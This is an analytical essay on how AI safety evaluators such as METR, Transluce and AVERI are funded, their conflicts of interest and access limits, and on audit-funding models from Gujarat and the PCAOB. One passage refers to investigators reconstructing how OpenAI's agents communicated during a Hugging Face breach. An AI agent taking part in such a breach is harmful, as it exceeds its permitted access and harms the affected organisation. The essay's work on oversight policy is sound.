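A public grant is worth more to a new organisation if it helps to attract other funders. The best evidence on this comes from grants to companies. The economist Sabrina Howell studied grants from the US Department of Energy to thousands of small technology firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would receive money. Firms that narrowly won a grant were therefore much like those that narrowly missed one, so later differences between the two groups were probably due to the grant.

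Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found that a first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners were also more likely to earn revenue and produced more patents. A second grant of about $1m had no clear effect on venture capital. Howell concluded that the first grant helped mainly because it paid for a prototype, which let founders show investors that the technology worked. The prestige of the award seemed to matter less. The effect was strongest for firms that had the most trouble raising money.

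These results favour small grants at the very start, such as BlueDot's seed grants or the lower end of Project Tailwind's pre-seed funding. But the results may not apply to nonprofits. Venture capitalists buy a share of future profits, so a working prototype gives them a reason to invest. Donors get no return, and they may take a government grant as a sign that someone else is already funding the work. A method for aligning AI is also harder to demonstrate than a better battery. And a firm with a prototype can approach hundreds of investors, whereas an AI safety group has perhaps a dozen large funders, many of whom listen to the same advisers.

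AISI could make a similar comparison, since its reviewers scored 101 full proposals and 41 of them got no money, but the sample would be too small to settle much. If AISI compared the 20 projects just above the funding cutoff with the 20 just below it, and its grants worked as well as those Howell studied, about four of the funded projects and two of the unfunded ones would find new funders. That difference could easily be chance. A more reliable comparison would require several funders to combine their records, which they could do fairly cheaply if they agreed to keep rejected applicants' scores and follow up on those applicants.

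### When a grant drives other money away

In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, a 2011 study of more than 8,000 American charities, the economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants. On that estimate, a charity that wins a $100,000 government grant ends up with about $25,000 more, plus whatever it saves on fundraising.

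Andreoni and Payne found that almost all of the fall in donations happened because charities spent less on fundraising once they had public money. Little of it came from donors seeing the grant and deciding that the charity needed them less. Their earlier study, from 2003, had found that arts and social service organisations cut back their fundraising in this way.

Cutting back on fundraising can be reasonable, because it gives staff more time for their work, but it is dangerous when the public money is temporary. A group that stopped talking to donors after winning an Alignment Project grant would have to rebuild those relationships just as its grant ran out, with no second round to apply to.

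Public money does not always have this effect. *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?*, a 2014 study by Andreoni, Payne and the economist Sarah Smith, compared British charities that won grants funded by the National Lottery with charities that applied and failed. It found no crowding out overall. Winners' incomes stayed higher for several years, especially at small charities, and the benefit seemed greater when the grant served as seed funding.

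The British study is probably the better guide for new AI safety groups, because it compares organisations that all wanted the same money and most new groups are small. But neither study covers a field with so few donors. Most AI safety groups do not raise money from the general public, so their income depends more on the decisions of a few grantmakers than on how many appeals they send out. If Coefficient cut its own grant to a nonprofit by the full amount of a new government grant, the nonprofit would gain nothing.

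A government could reduce this risk by offering part of its money as a challenge grant, but it would need to choose the condition carefully. If the condition were raising matching funds, a group with a well-known founder might meet it in a week, while an unknown team with an equally good idea might fail to raise the private money and lose the public money too.

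## METR, Transluce and AVERI and their rules on donors

Much of the new money for AI safety comes from people who work at AI companies or own shares in them, so evaluators that accept it have donors with a stake in their findings. Three American nonprofits each handle this problem differently. METR measures what advanced AI agents can do and reviews companies' claims about risk. Transluce builds software for examining AI systems and publishes its own evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) studies how outsiders could audit AI companies and has begun to run trial audits.

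| Kind of support | METR | Transluce | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from AI companies | Has taken none | Allows it with disclosure, but received none in 2025 | Refuses it |
| Gifts from the companies' executives | Refuses them | Allows them with disclosure | Refuses them |
| Gifts from the companies' other employees | Refuses them | Allows them with disclosure | Accepts them |
| Free use of AI models | Accepts it | Accepts it with disclosure | Accepts it |

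### Who may give

METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies (those that develop the most advanced models). This presumably includes grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. METR used to be less strict. In an undated fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to gifts from company employees as long as senior decision-makers were excluded and the total stayed below half of METR's funding.

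Anthropic's employees have pledged shares worth about $29bn at early December's price, but METR's stricter rule bars it from taking any of that money while the donors still work at Anthropic. METR could use the money because it competes with AI companies for staff. Barnes explained that METR needs people who can follow the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, and that such people could usually work at the companies instead.

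Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI developers and publishes their share of its revenue. Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted donations, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026. Transluce may also charge developers for evaluations, although it had not carried out a paid one as of that update. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and it holds no shares in AI developers. Staff who have a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant, may not evaluate that developer's systems.

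The combined 38% would have met METR's old limit, but it is still a large share to receive from people whose wealth may depend on two of the companies Transluce examines. The donors' influence depends partly on how many there are, which is not in the policy. If only three Anthropic employees gave the 32%, Transluce would find it hard to risk offending any of them. With 300 donors, no single one would matter much, though a fall in Anthropic's shares could still affect them all.

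Transluce's figure counts a donor as an employee only if that person worked for a developer at the time of the gift, so it would leave out someone who left Anthropic a month before giving and kept $10m in shares. As more employees grow rich and leave, the published proportion could fall even if the donors' financial interests stayed the same. METR's published ban does not mention former employees either.

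*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of AI policy news, reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It has received gifts from other current and former employees of these companies, whom its founder, Miles Brundage, describes as people who want more accountability. A junior engineer has less reason than a chief executive to protect the company's reputation, and cannot grant or refuse an evaluator access. But both lose money if the company's shares fall, and AVERI has not published how much of its funding comes from current and former employees.

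At its launch, AVERI also reported that no donor supplied a majority of its funding. It would therefore not lose most of its income if one donor left, but several donors with the same interest could still supply most of it between them. Two Anthropic engineers, for example, could each give 40%.

All three groups accept free use of AI models, which companies normally sell by the token (a short piece of text). SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an evaluator is not independent if it refuses cash but takes tokens worth millions of dollars. Some of these tokens are necessary because nobody can test a model without running it. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money. METR calls the supply "significant" but does not give its value. Publishing the value at list prices would show how much METR would have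 to raise if the companies stopped giving it tokens.

### What it costs to start an evaluator

METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its first large funding came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund ambitious projects. The sum was about $17m, although METR's funding page does not state it. Later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European Union's AI Office supplies a small part of METR's income. METR's *Why donate?* presents this range of donors as a way to keep its evaluations trustworthy.

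Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before leaving in October 2024. Halcyon Futures supported him before he announced AVERI in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had by then raised $7.5m towards a target of $13m, meant to pay for 14 staff for two years. The target works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs. At that rate, the $7.5m would cover 14 people for about 14 months, or the seven staff it had at launch for more than two years.

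Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists AVERI's other early funders, including Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, which specialises in AI insurance. The insurer has a commercial interest in audits because they could check whether its customers meet the standards it writes. It should want strict audits, since lenient ones could hide risks it insures. Mike McCormick, who founded Halcyon, sits on AVERI's board, so one of AVERI's donors helps to oversee it.

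METR reportedly has about 35 employees. If each costs as much as AVERI budgeted per employee, METR needs around $16m a year, and another grant the size of the Audacious Project's would last about a year. METR therefore has to raise a lot of money outside the AI companies every year, while those companies and their staff control a growing share of the available money.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum requires

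METR, Transluce and AVERI belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent outside evaluation. AVERI staff helped write it, but Brundage regards it as an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter successor.

AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and apply a conflict of interest policy, and disclose any conflicts relevant to each evaluation. Transluce wrote its policy to meet this requirement, so the standard apparently allows an evaluator to take a third of its revenue from a developer's employees.

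The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets firmer conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In this open letter of 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations called on all frontier companies to admit such evaluators. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept payment that depends on its findings. These conditions do not rule out a fixed fee or gifts from employees.

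A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to write a flattering report, since the evaluator gets the same money for a damaging one. But the evaluator may still hope that a flattering report will win it another contract.

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in AEF-1. One is that the standard bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't bar a rival that might benefit from a harsh report. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on with the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

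Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that this conflict of interest affects.

### Does Coefficient's money reach METR?

METR has the strictest donor rules of the three, but it drew most of the criticism in autumn 2026 because it was the evaluator Anthropic had named. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators "such as METR" in the company and cited the supervisors regulators place inside banks as a precedent.

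Within days Bass (2026) claimed on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass argued that METR's funders depend on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and that Good Ventures depends on Anthropic shares worth more than $7bn. Gyges claimed more narrowly that METR had mostly cut its ties with Coefficient, the couple's main channel for AI safety grants, but that $10m of Coefficient's money had reached it through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

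METR takes no cash from Anthropic, so it is not on the company's payroll. It is harder to establish whether METR receives money from Moskovitz and Tuna, because their money could reach it by several routes.

| Possible route | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| A direct grant | METR names neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures as a donor, but its list ends with "many others" |
| The Alignment Research Center | Coefficient, under its old name, funded the centre that METR grew out of |
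| RAND | Gyges reports $10m, but METR's list does not name RAND |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | METR names SFF, which recommended $548,000 for it in 2025, before Moskovitz became a funder |

METR's public donor list shows no current money from Coefficient or Good Ventures, but does not rule it out. METR has a historical link to them through the Alignment Research Center. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND tacitly understood that the $10m RAND grant would go to METR, but concedes that there is no proof. If Gyges is right, this grant would matter most, because it could cover more than half a year of METR's costs. Moskovitz's money could also have reached METR through SFF in 2026, when he supplied 46% of its main round.

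METR also has a link to Anthropic through SFF, which it openly names as a donor. SFF's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, has a stake in Anthropic and led its first large investment round in 2021. This link does not depend on the disputed RAND grant.

Even so, these links would give METR only a weak reason to go easy on Anthropic. A cash grant METR has already received keeps its value if Anthropic's shares fall, so only future grants are at risk. To protect grants that come through RAND, METR would have to soften a report to support Anthropic's share price, hoping that Moskovitz and Tuna would stay rich enough for Coefficient to fund RAND again and that RAND would then fund METR. Transluce's tie is much more direct, since nearly a third of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees. AVERI openly lists Coefficient as a donor. Neither Transluce nor AVERI attracted as much suspicion as METR.

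METR could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing how much each large donor gave and who originally gave the money it receives through intermediaries. Transluce's percentages show that an evaluator can disclose a good deal without naming individual donors.

Shared donors are a separate concern that applies to the whole AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among the forum's members and described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. Some of these links are easy to confirm. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.

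Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the groups that assess oil companies. The comparison is a fair test of public trust, but it does not show that any finding was wrong. It suggests that the public should not treat twelve evaluators as fully independent of one another, because the same few funders and advisers may have shaped several of them.

### Spouses, friends and former colleagues

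Donor rules don't address personal ties, and METR has many to AI companies. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI companies. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient whom METR thanked in some of its early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

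Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Curi does not name them, and an executive may have other reasons to want a different evaluator. But the article gives two examples of close ties. One lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

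A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The dates support this, as METR published its report on 26 August and news of the appointment came in September. The reply addresses the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating OpenAI, but it does not establish when the two sides first discussed the appointment, which would also matter to an outside reader.

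Bak-Coleman found a weakness of this kind in AEF-1's checklist, which covers people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time but has no specific question about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's flotation, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source.

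In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that assessed OpenAI and other companies. The report's checklist did not mention the researcher's recent job at OpenAI. Similarly, a former OpenAI consultant helped write Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o after contributing to that model's official safety documentation.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from the companies are well suited to assess their models. They are partly right, because an evaluator that hired nobody with experience at an AI company would probably understand less of what it saw. But a small community needs better rules about conflicts of interest, because they will come up more often.

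The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose relevant interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily adopt the same period. Barring everyone with such interests from an evaluation would be much harder, because METR has only about 35 employees and would lose some of those who know the companies best. As a compromise, these employees could explain how a company works while colleagues without such interests write the conclusions.

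METR already has a test for these cases. Staff write down the details of a potential conflict and ask whether an outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is sensible, but METR's own staff apply it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an outside accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

### Access that a company can withdraw

An evaluator with unobjectionable donors and no friends in the industry would still need the developer's permission to see anything important. METR works by invitation and lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

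In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic supplied the team with equipment and workspace. METR may publish its results, but the article adds that Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. In its November assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up their research, but readers have no way to judge whether this justified the redactions.

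The investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how its agents had communicated. They had agreed at the start to limits set by OpenAI, so they did not examine how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI published its own account of that question on the same day, so the public has only the company's account of the part that matters most for preventing a repeat.

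AVERI's first trial audit shows that this problem remains even when the evaluator takes no payment. In August 2026 it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on questions that Google could not read. AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Neither organisation published a safety score. That was reasonable for a pilot meant to test a method, but the public would learn little from a full audit on the same terms.

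There is some evidence against the charge that dependence on access makes METR timid. Its public *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic later gave METR more access. One case cannot show what METR would do if it expected a report to end the relationship, or what Anthropic would do after a finding that threatened to delay a product.

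METR has warned people not to expect too much of it. In its earlier statement *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, that its work on them consisted of informal pilots, and that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". It has gained much more access since then, but no more legal power. Gyges is right that METR cannot check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, though METR can publish information that nobody else outside the company would have.

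### When the developer pays

Anthropic has a quite different relationship with its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, a large consulting firm it chose in September 2026 to test its models and safeguards from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200m a year, enough to pay for about 430 people at AVERI's budgeted cost per person.

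Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better but argues that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition against other significant business, which the forum published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement.

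Accenture has thousands of other clients and could survive the loss of this contract, whereas a 35-person nonprofit that came to rely on Anthropic might not. Its reputation with those clients also gives it a reason to do the work properly. Arthur Andersen had many other clients too, but it still ignored signs of fraud at Enron.

Donors will find it hard to close the gap in scale. Every frontier company would need several evaluators to meet the forum's conditions, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too small and unpredictable to fund that many. They proposed a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would start with money from its founding members. But the companies' earlier joint effort, the AI Safety Fund, appears to be winding down.

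Demand for audits is likely to grow because an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028. AVERI supported the bill. The law should make it harder for a company to refuse every auditor, but the company can presumably still choose the one it expects to be most lenient. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", so that AI companies could fund an auditor without it having to please the company it is auditing.

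## Paying auditors from a common pool in Gujarat and the United States

In most industries, including AI, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Economists working in the Indian state of Gujarat tested paying auditors from a common pool instead. In the United States, companies still pay their own financial auditors, but a compulsory levy now funds the body that checks the auditors' work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

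Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the study each hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000.

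Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

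- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

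Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the repeat checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

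Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths across all pollutants, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms.

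About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and air pollution did not clearly change. The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant's pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. An honest report therefore mattered most to the worst polluters. The size of the average fall is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to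 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot show how much the central pool contributed, because the plants in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new system, the bonus for accuracy and the checks on auditors' work. The bonus began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after learning that someone had checked one of their plants.

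The researchers argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, a lenient auditor will win more work. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor, or the auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the readings. This is a good argument against an AI fund that would pay evaluators while letting developers choose them, though it rests on reasoning and not on an experimental result.

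The experiment also did not test a levy, so it does not show whether factories would have accepted a compulsory charge. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, about $150,000 a year at 45,000 rupees per audit, and the plants contributed nothing. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost society $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

Parts of Gujarat's system would be hard to copy in AI evaluation. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second team can measure it with the same equipment. But much of an AI evaluation depends on judgement, and the model may have changed by the time someone repeats the test. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members. Random assignment among so few would sometimes produce a poor match. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor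 needs time to learn how a client works, and these would suit AI companies.

### From dues to a levy

The US accounting profession set up the Public Oversight Board in 1977 to avoid new legislation after a series of corporate scandals. The board oversaw a programme in which audit firms reviewed one another's work. About 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 listed companies, paid for it through dues, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). In theory the board set its own budget.

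That freedom failed its main test in 2000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had asked the board to examine whether the largest audit firms were independent of their clients. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the request followed SEC findings about PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of those firms. On 3 May, Brumbeloe (2000), an official at the profession's trade association, wrote to the board that the association's section for these firms would not pay for the reviews until everyone agreed on whether and how to do them.

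In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Lynn Turner on Legislation That Would Eliminate the PCAOB*, Turner, a former chief accountant at the SEC, later recalled that the firms had withheld all the board's funding. But the letter covers only the special reviews, and the firms may have wanted mainly to settle their scope. Even so, the reviews never took place. The largest firms agreed to a more limited version, but the board was unable to carry it out over the next 21 months. The board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, told the Senate that the profession had also insisted on capping the board's funding during negotiations over a new charter. The first cap was $5.2m.

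In January 2002, weeks after Enron collapsed, the board voted to disband. The immediate reason was that the SEC had negotiated a replacement with the profession without including the board, but the board also cited the profession's refusal to pay in May 2000. It recommended funding any successor through fees on listed companies, so that the profession could not withhold the money again.

Congress adopted that idea in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a second large accounting scandal, at the telecoms company WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms, sets auditing standards and can fine firms that break them.

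The PCAOB draws up a budget each year, and the SEC must approve the budget and the total levy, as it did for 2026 in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). Under the act, listed companies then share their part of the levy in proportion to their average market value over the previous year. The PCAOB's rules exempt the smallest companies. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* puts the 2026 levy at $280.3m for listed companies and $25.7m for brokers and dealers. A listed company with 1% of the paying companies' total market value would owe about $2.8m.

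The table shows how the American reform differs from the Gujarat experiment.

| System | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor's work | Who pays for the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers choose and a pool pays | Engineering colleges | The study |
| United States before 2002 | The company | Other audit firms, under the Public Oversight Board | Audit firms |
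| United States since 2002 | The company | The PCAOB | Listed companies, brokers and dealers |

An American company can therefore still drop an auditor it finds too strict. The levy keeps the inspectors independent of the audit firms, but the auditors themselves still have a conflict of interest.

### Attempts to cut or absorb the PCAOB

Politicians can cut off the PCAOB's funding, although audit firms cannot. In April 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives released a draft law to defund the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA monitoring proposed changes to public company auditing oversight*. The committee advanced the measure in May, but the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, struck it out. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July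 at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins.

The SEC then used its power over the PCAOB's budget to cut spending. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC approved $362.1m for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4% to $306m. It also cut pay by 52% for the chair and 42% for other members. Atkins said in a statement carried by CFO Dive that the new salaries were closer to "the ethos of public service". The PCAOB expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 over the year.

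The PCAOB has also begun to change how it works. In June 2026 its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to revamp its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). It has proposed dropping some of its 2024 rules, including one requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It was still operating in November, when it created five enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

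The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* objects that the levy lets the PCAOB, a private body, in effect tax every listed company without asking Congress for money each year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the original law made the PCAOB's members too hard to remove, but it let the PCAOB continue. The 2026 cuts weaken Cato's objection, because the SEC reduced the levy sharply without a new law.

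### An audit board for AI

Miles Brundage of AVERI wants a similar body for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, on which he is lead author, recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them and remove accreditation for poor work. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusions, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat.

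A government would give final approval to the standards. To make it harder for one country or industry to control the body, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes using varied sources of funding, filling many board seats with people from outside AI and auditing, and giving several governments a role in appointing and removing board members. Brundage also wants the body to pay more than a government can, so that it can compete for AI experts. The pay cuts at the PCAOB show that an official who controls the budget can undo this by lowering salaries.

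The proposal leaves open who should pay the AI auditors. It calls for research on alternatives to payment by the developer and for progress by the end of 2026, but in September Anthropic still saw no pooled fund it could use. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) goes further and describes significant benefits in having a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay it, with an oversight board to check the work.

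Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the US government was considering a different model. It would create a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published a similar plan that week, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it. Their support could make a law easier to pass, but it is also a reason to examine who would control the body's budget.

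### Splitting a $100m levy

Suppose a law charged five hypothetical developers a total of $100m a year. That would pay for about 215 people at AVERI's budgeted cost per employee. The law could base each developer's share on its revenue or on its training compute, the computing power it uses to train its models.

| Developer | Revenue | Share of training compute | Levy by revenue | Levy by compute |
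|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which sells a popular chatbot | $50bn | 30% | $50m | $30m |
| Birch, which sells to businesses | $30bn | 25% | $30m | $25m |
| Cedar, which sells small, cheap models | $15bn | 10% | $15m | $10m |
| Dogwood, which gives most of its models away | $4bn | 10% | $4m | $10m |
| Elm, a new company training one very large model | $1bn | 25% | $1m | $25m |

Alder, Birch and Cedar pay more if the law bases bills on revenue, while Dogwood and Elm pay more if it bases them on compute. Switching from revenue to compute raises Elm's bill from 0.1% of its revenue to 2.5%.

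Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to tax authorities, though a company such as Google would have to separate its AI income from the rest. It is also a fair measure of who can afford to pay. But if contributions were based on revenue, Elm could be training the most dangerous model of the five while contributing almost nothing.

Compute is more closely tied to the work that creates new risks, but developers often keep it secret, and it can be a misleading measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against relying on the compute used for pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, because later training and the compute used to run models have become more important. If the levy counted only pre-training, developers could lower their bills by shifting work to other stages.

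Basing fees on market value, as the PCAOB does, would work badly for AI because some developers are private companies without a daily share price, and others belong to groups that earn most of their money from other businesses.

A levy on revenue is probably the better starting point, as long as the amount a company pays does not determine how closely auditors examine it. Elm could pay $1m and still receive the most thorough audit.

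### Laws, large firms and politicians

Only a government can make a levy compulsory, and legislation may take years. Bowsher told the Senate that in August 2000 neither the Public Oversight Board nor a panel of auditing experts expected Congress to create a statutory body for the profession. Congress did so less than two years later, after investors lost large sums at Enron and WorldCom. Supporters of an AI levy may also have to wait for a disaster, but they can agree on the formula and test the audit methods beforehand. Until a levy is compulsory, *Frontier AI Auditing* relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, which a determined developer can ignore.

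A levy could also help large developers keep out new ones. The risk is greatest with a charge on compute, since $25m could stop a company like Elm from training its model. An exemption for small companies would help, but the other companies would have to cover their share. If the law exempted Elm from the compute levy, Birch's bill would rise from $25m to about $33m.

Compared with the present system, though, a levy on revenue can favour small companies. If each of the five developers had to buy its own $20m audit, Elm would pay $20m instead of $1m. The standards are more likely than the levy to harm small companies. A large developer can afford hundreds of staff to prepare documents for auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some start-ups might abandon a product because they could not manage even a basic audit. Strict accreditation could similarly shut out small evaluators and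 leave the work to large accounting firms.

The third objection is that a levy replaces dependence on companies with dependence on politicians. This is the most serious objection, because this has already happened to the PCAOB. A government that wanted to protect a favoured AI company could cut the inspectors' budget or replace their chair.

The PCAOB depends on politicians, but it is still in a stronger position than the Public Oversight Board was. The audit firms stopped an investigation with a letter and capped the board's funding at $5.2m. The PCAOB has lost money and staff, but it still has $362.1m for 2026, and its opponents failed to abolish it because that required Congress to change the law. The SEC also had to publish its cuts to the PCAOB, so investors and journalists could object.

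Congress could better protect an AI body by fixing its budget for several years at a time. That would stop a hostile official from cutting the budget after an unwelcome report, but it would also make the budget harder to cut if the body were wasting money.

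## Let's Encrypt and free security for websites

A levy usually needs a law, but Let's Encrypt has run for 11 years on mostly voluntary payments. It issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, and its nonprofit parent, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), charges nothing for them. In its annual report, ISRG (2025) counted 762m websites using the service, up from 492m a year earlier.

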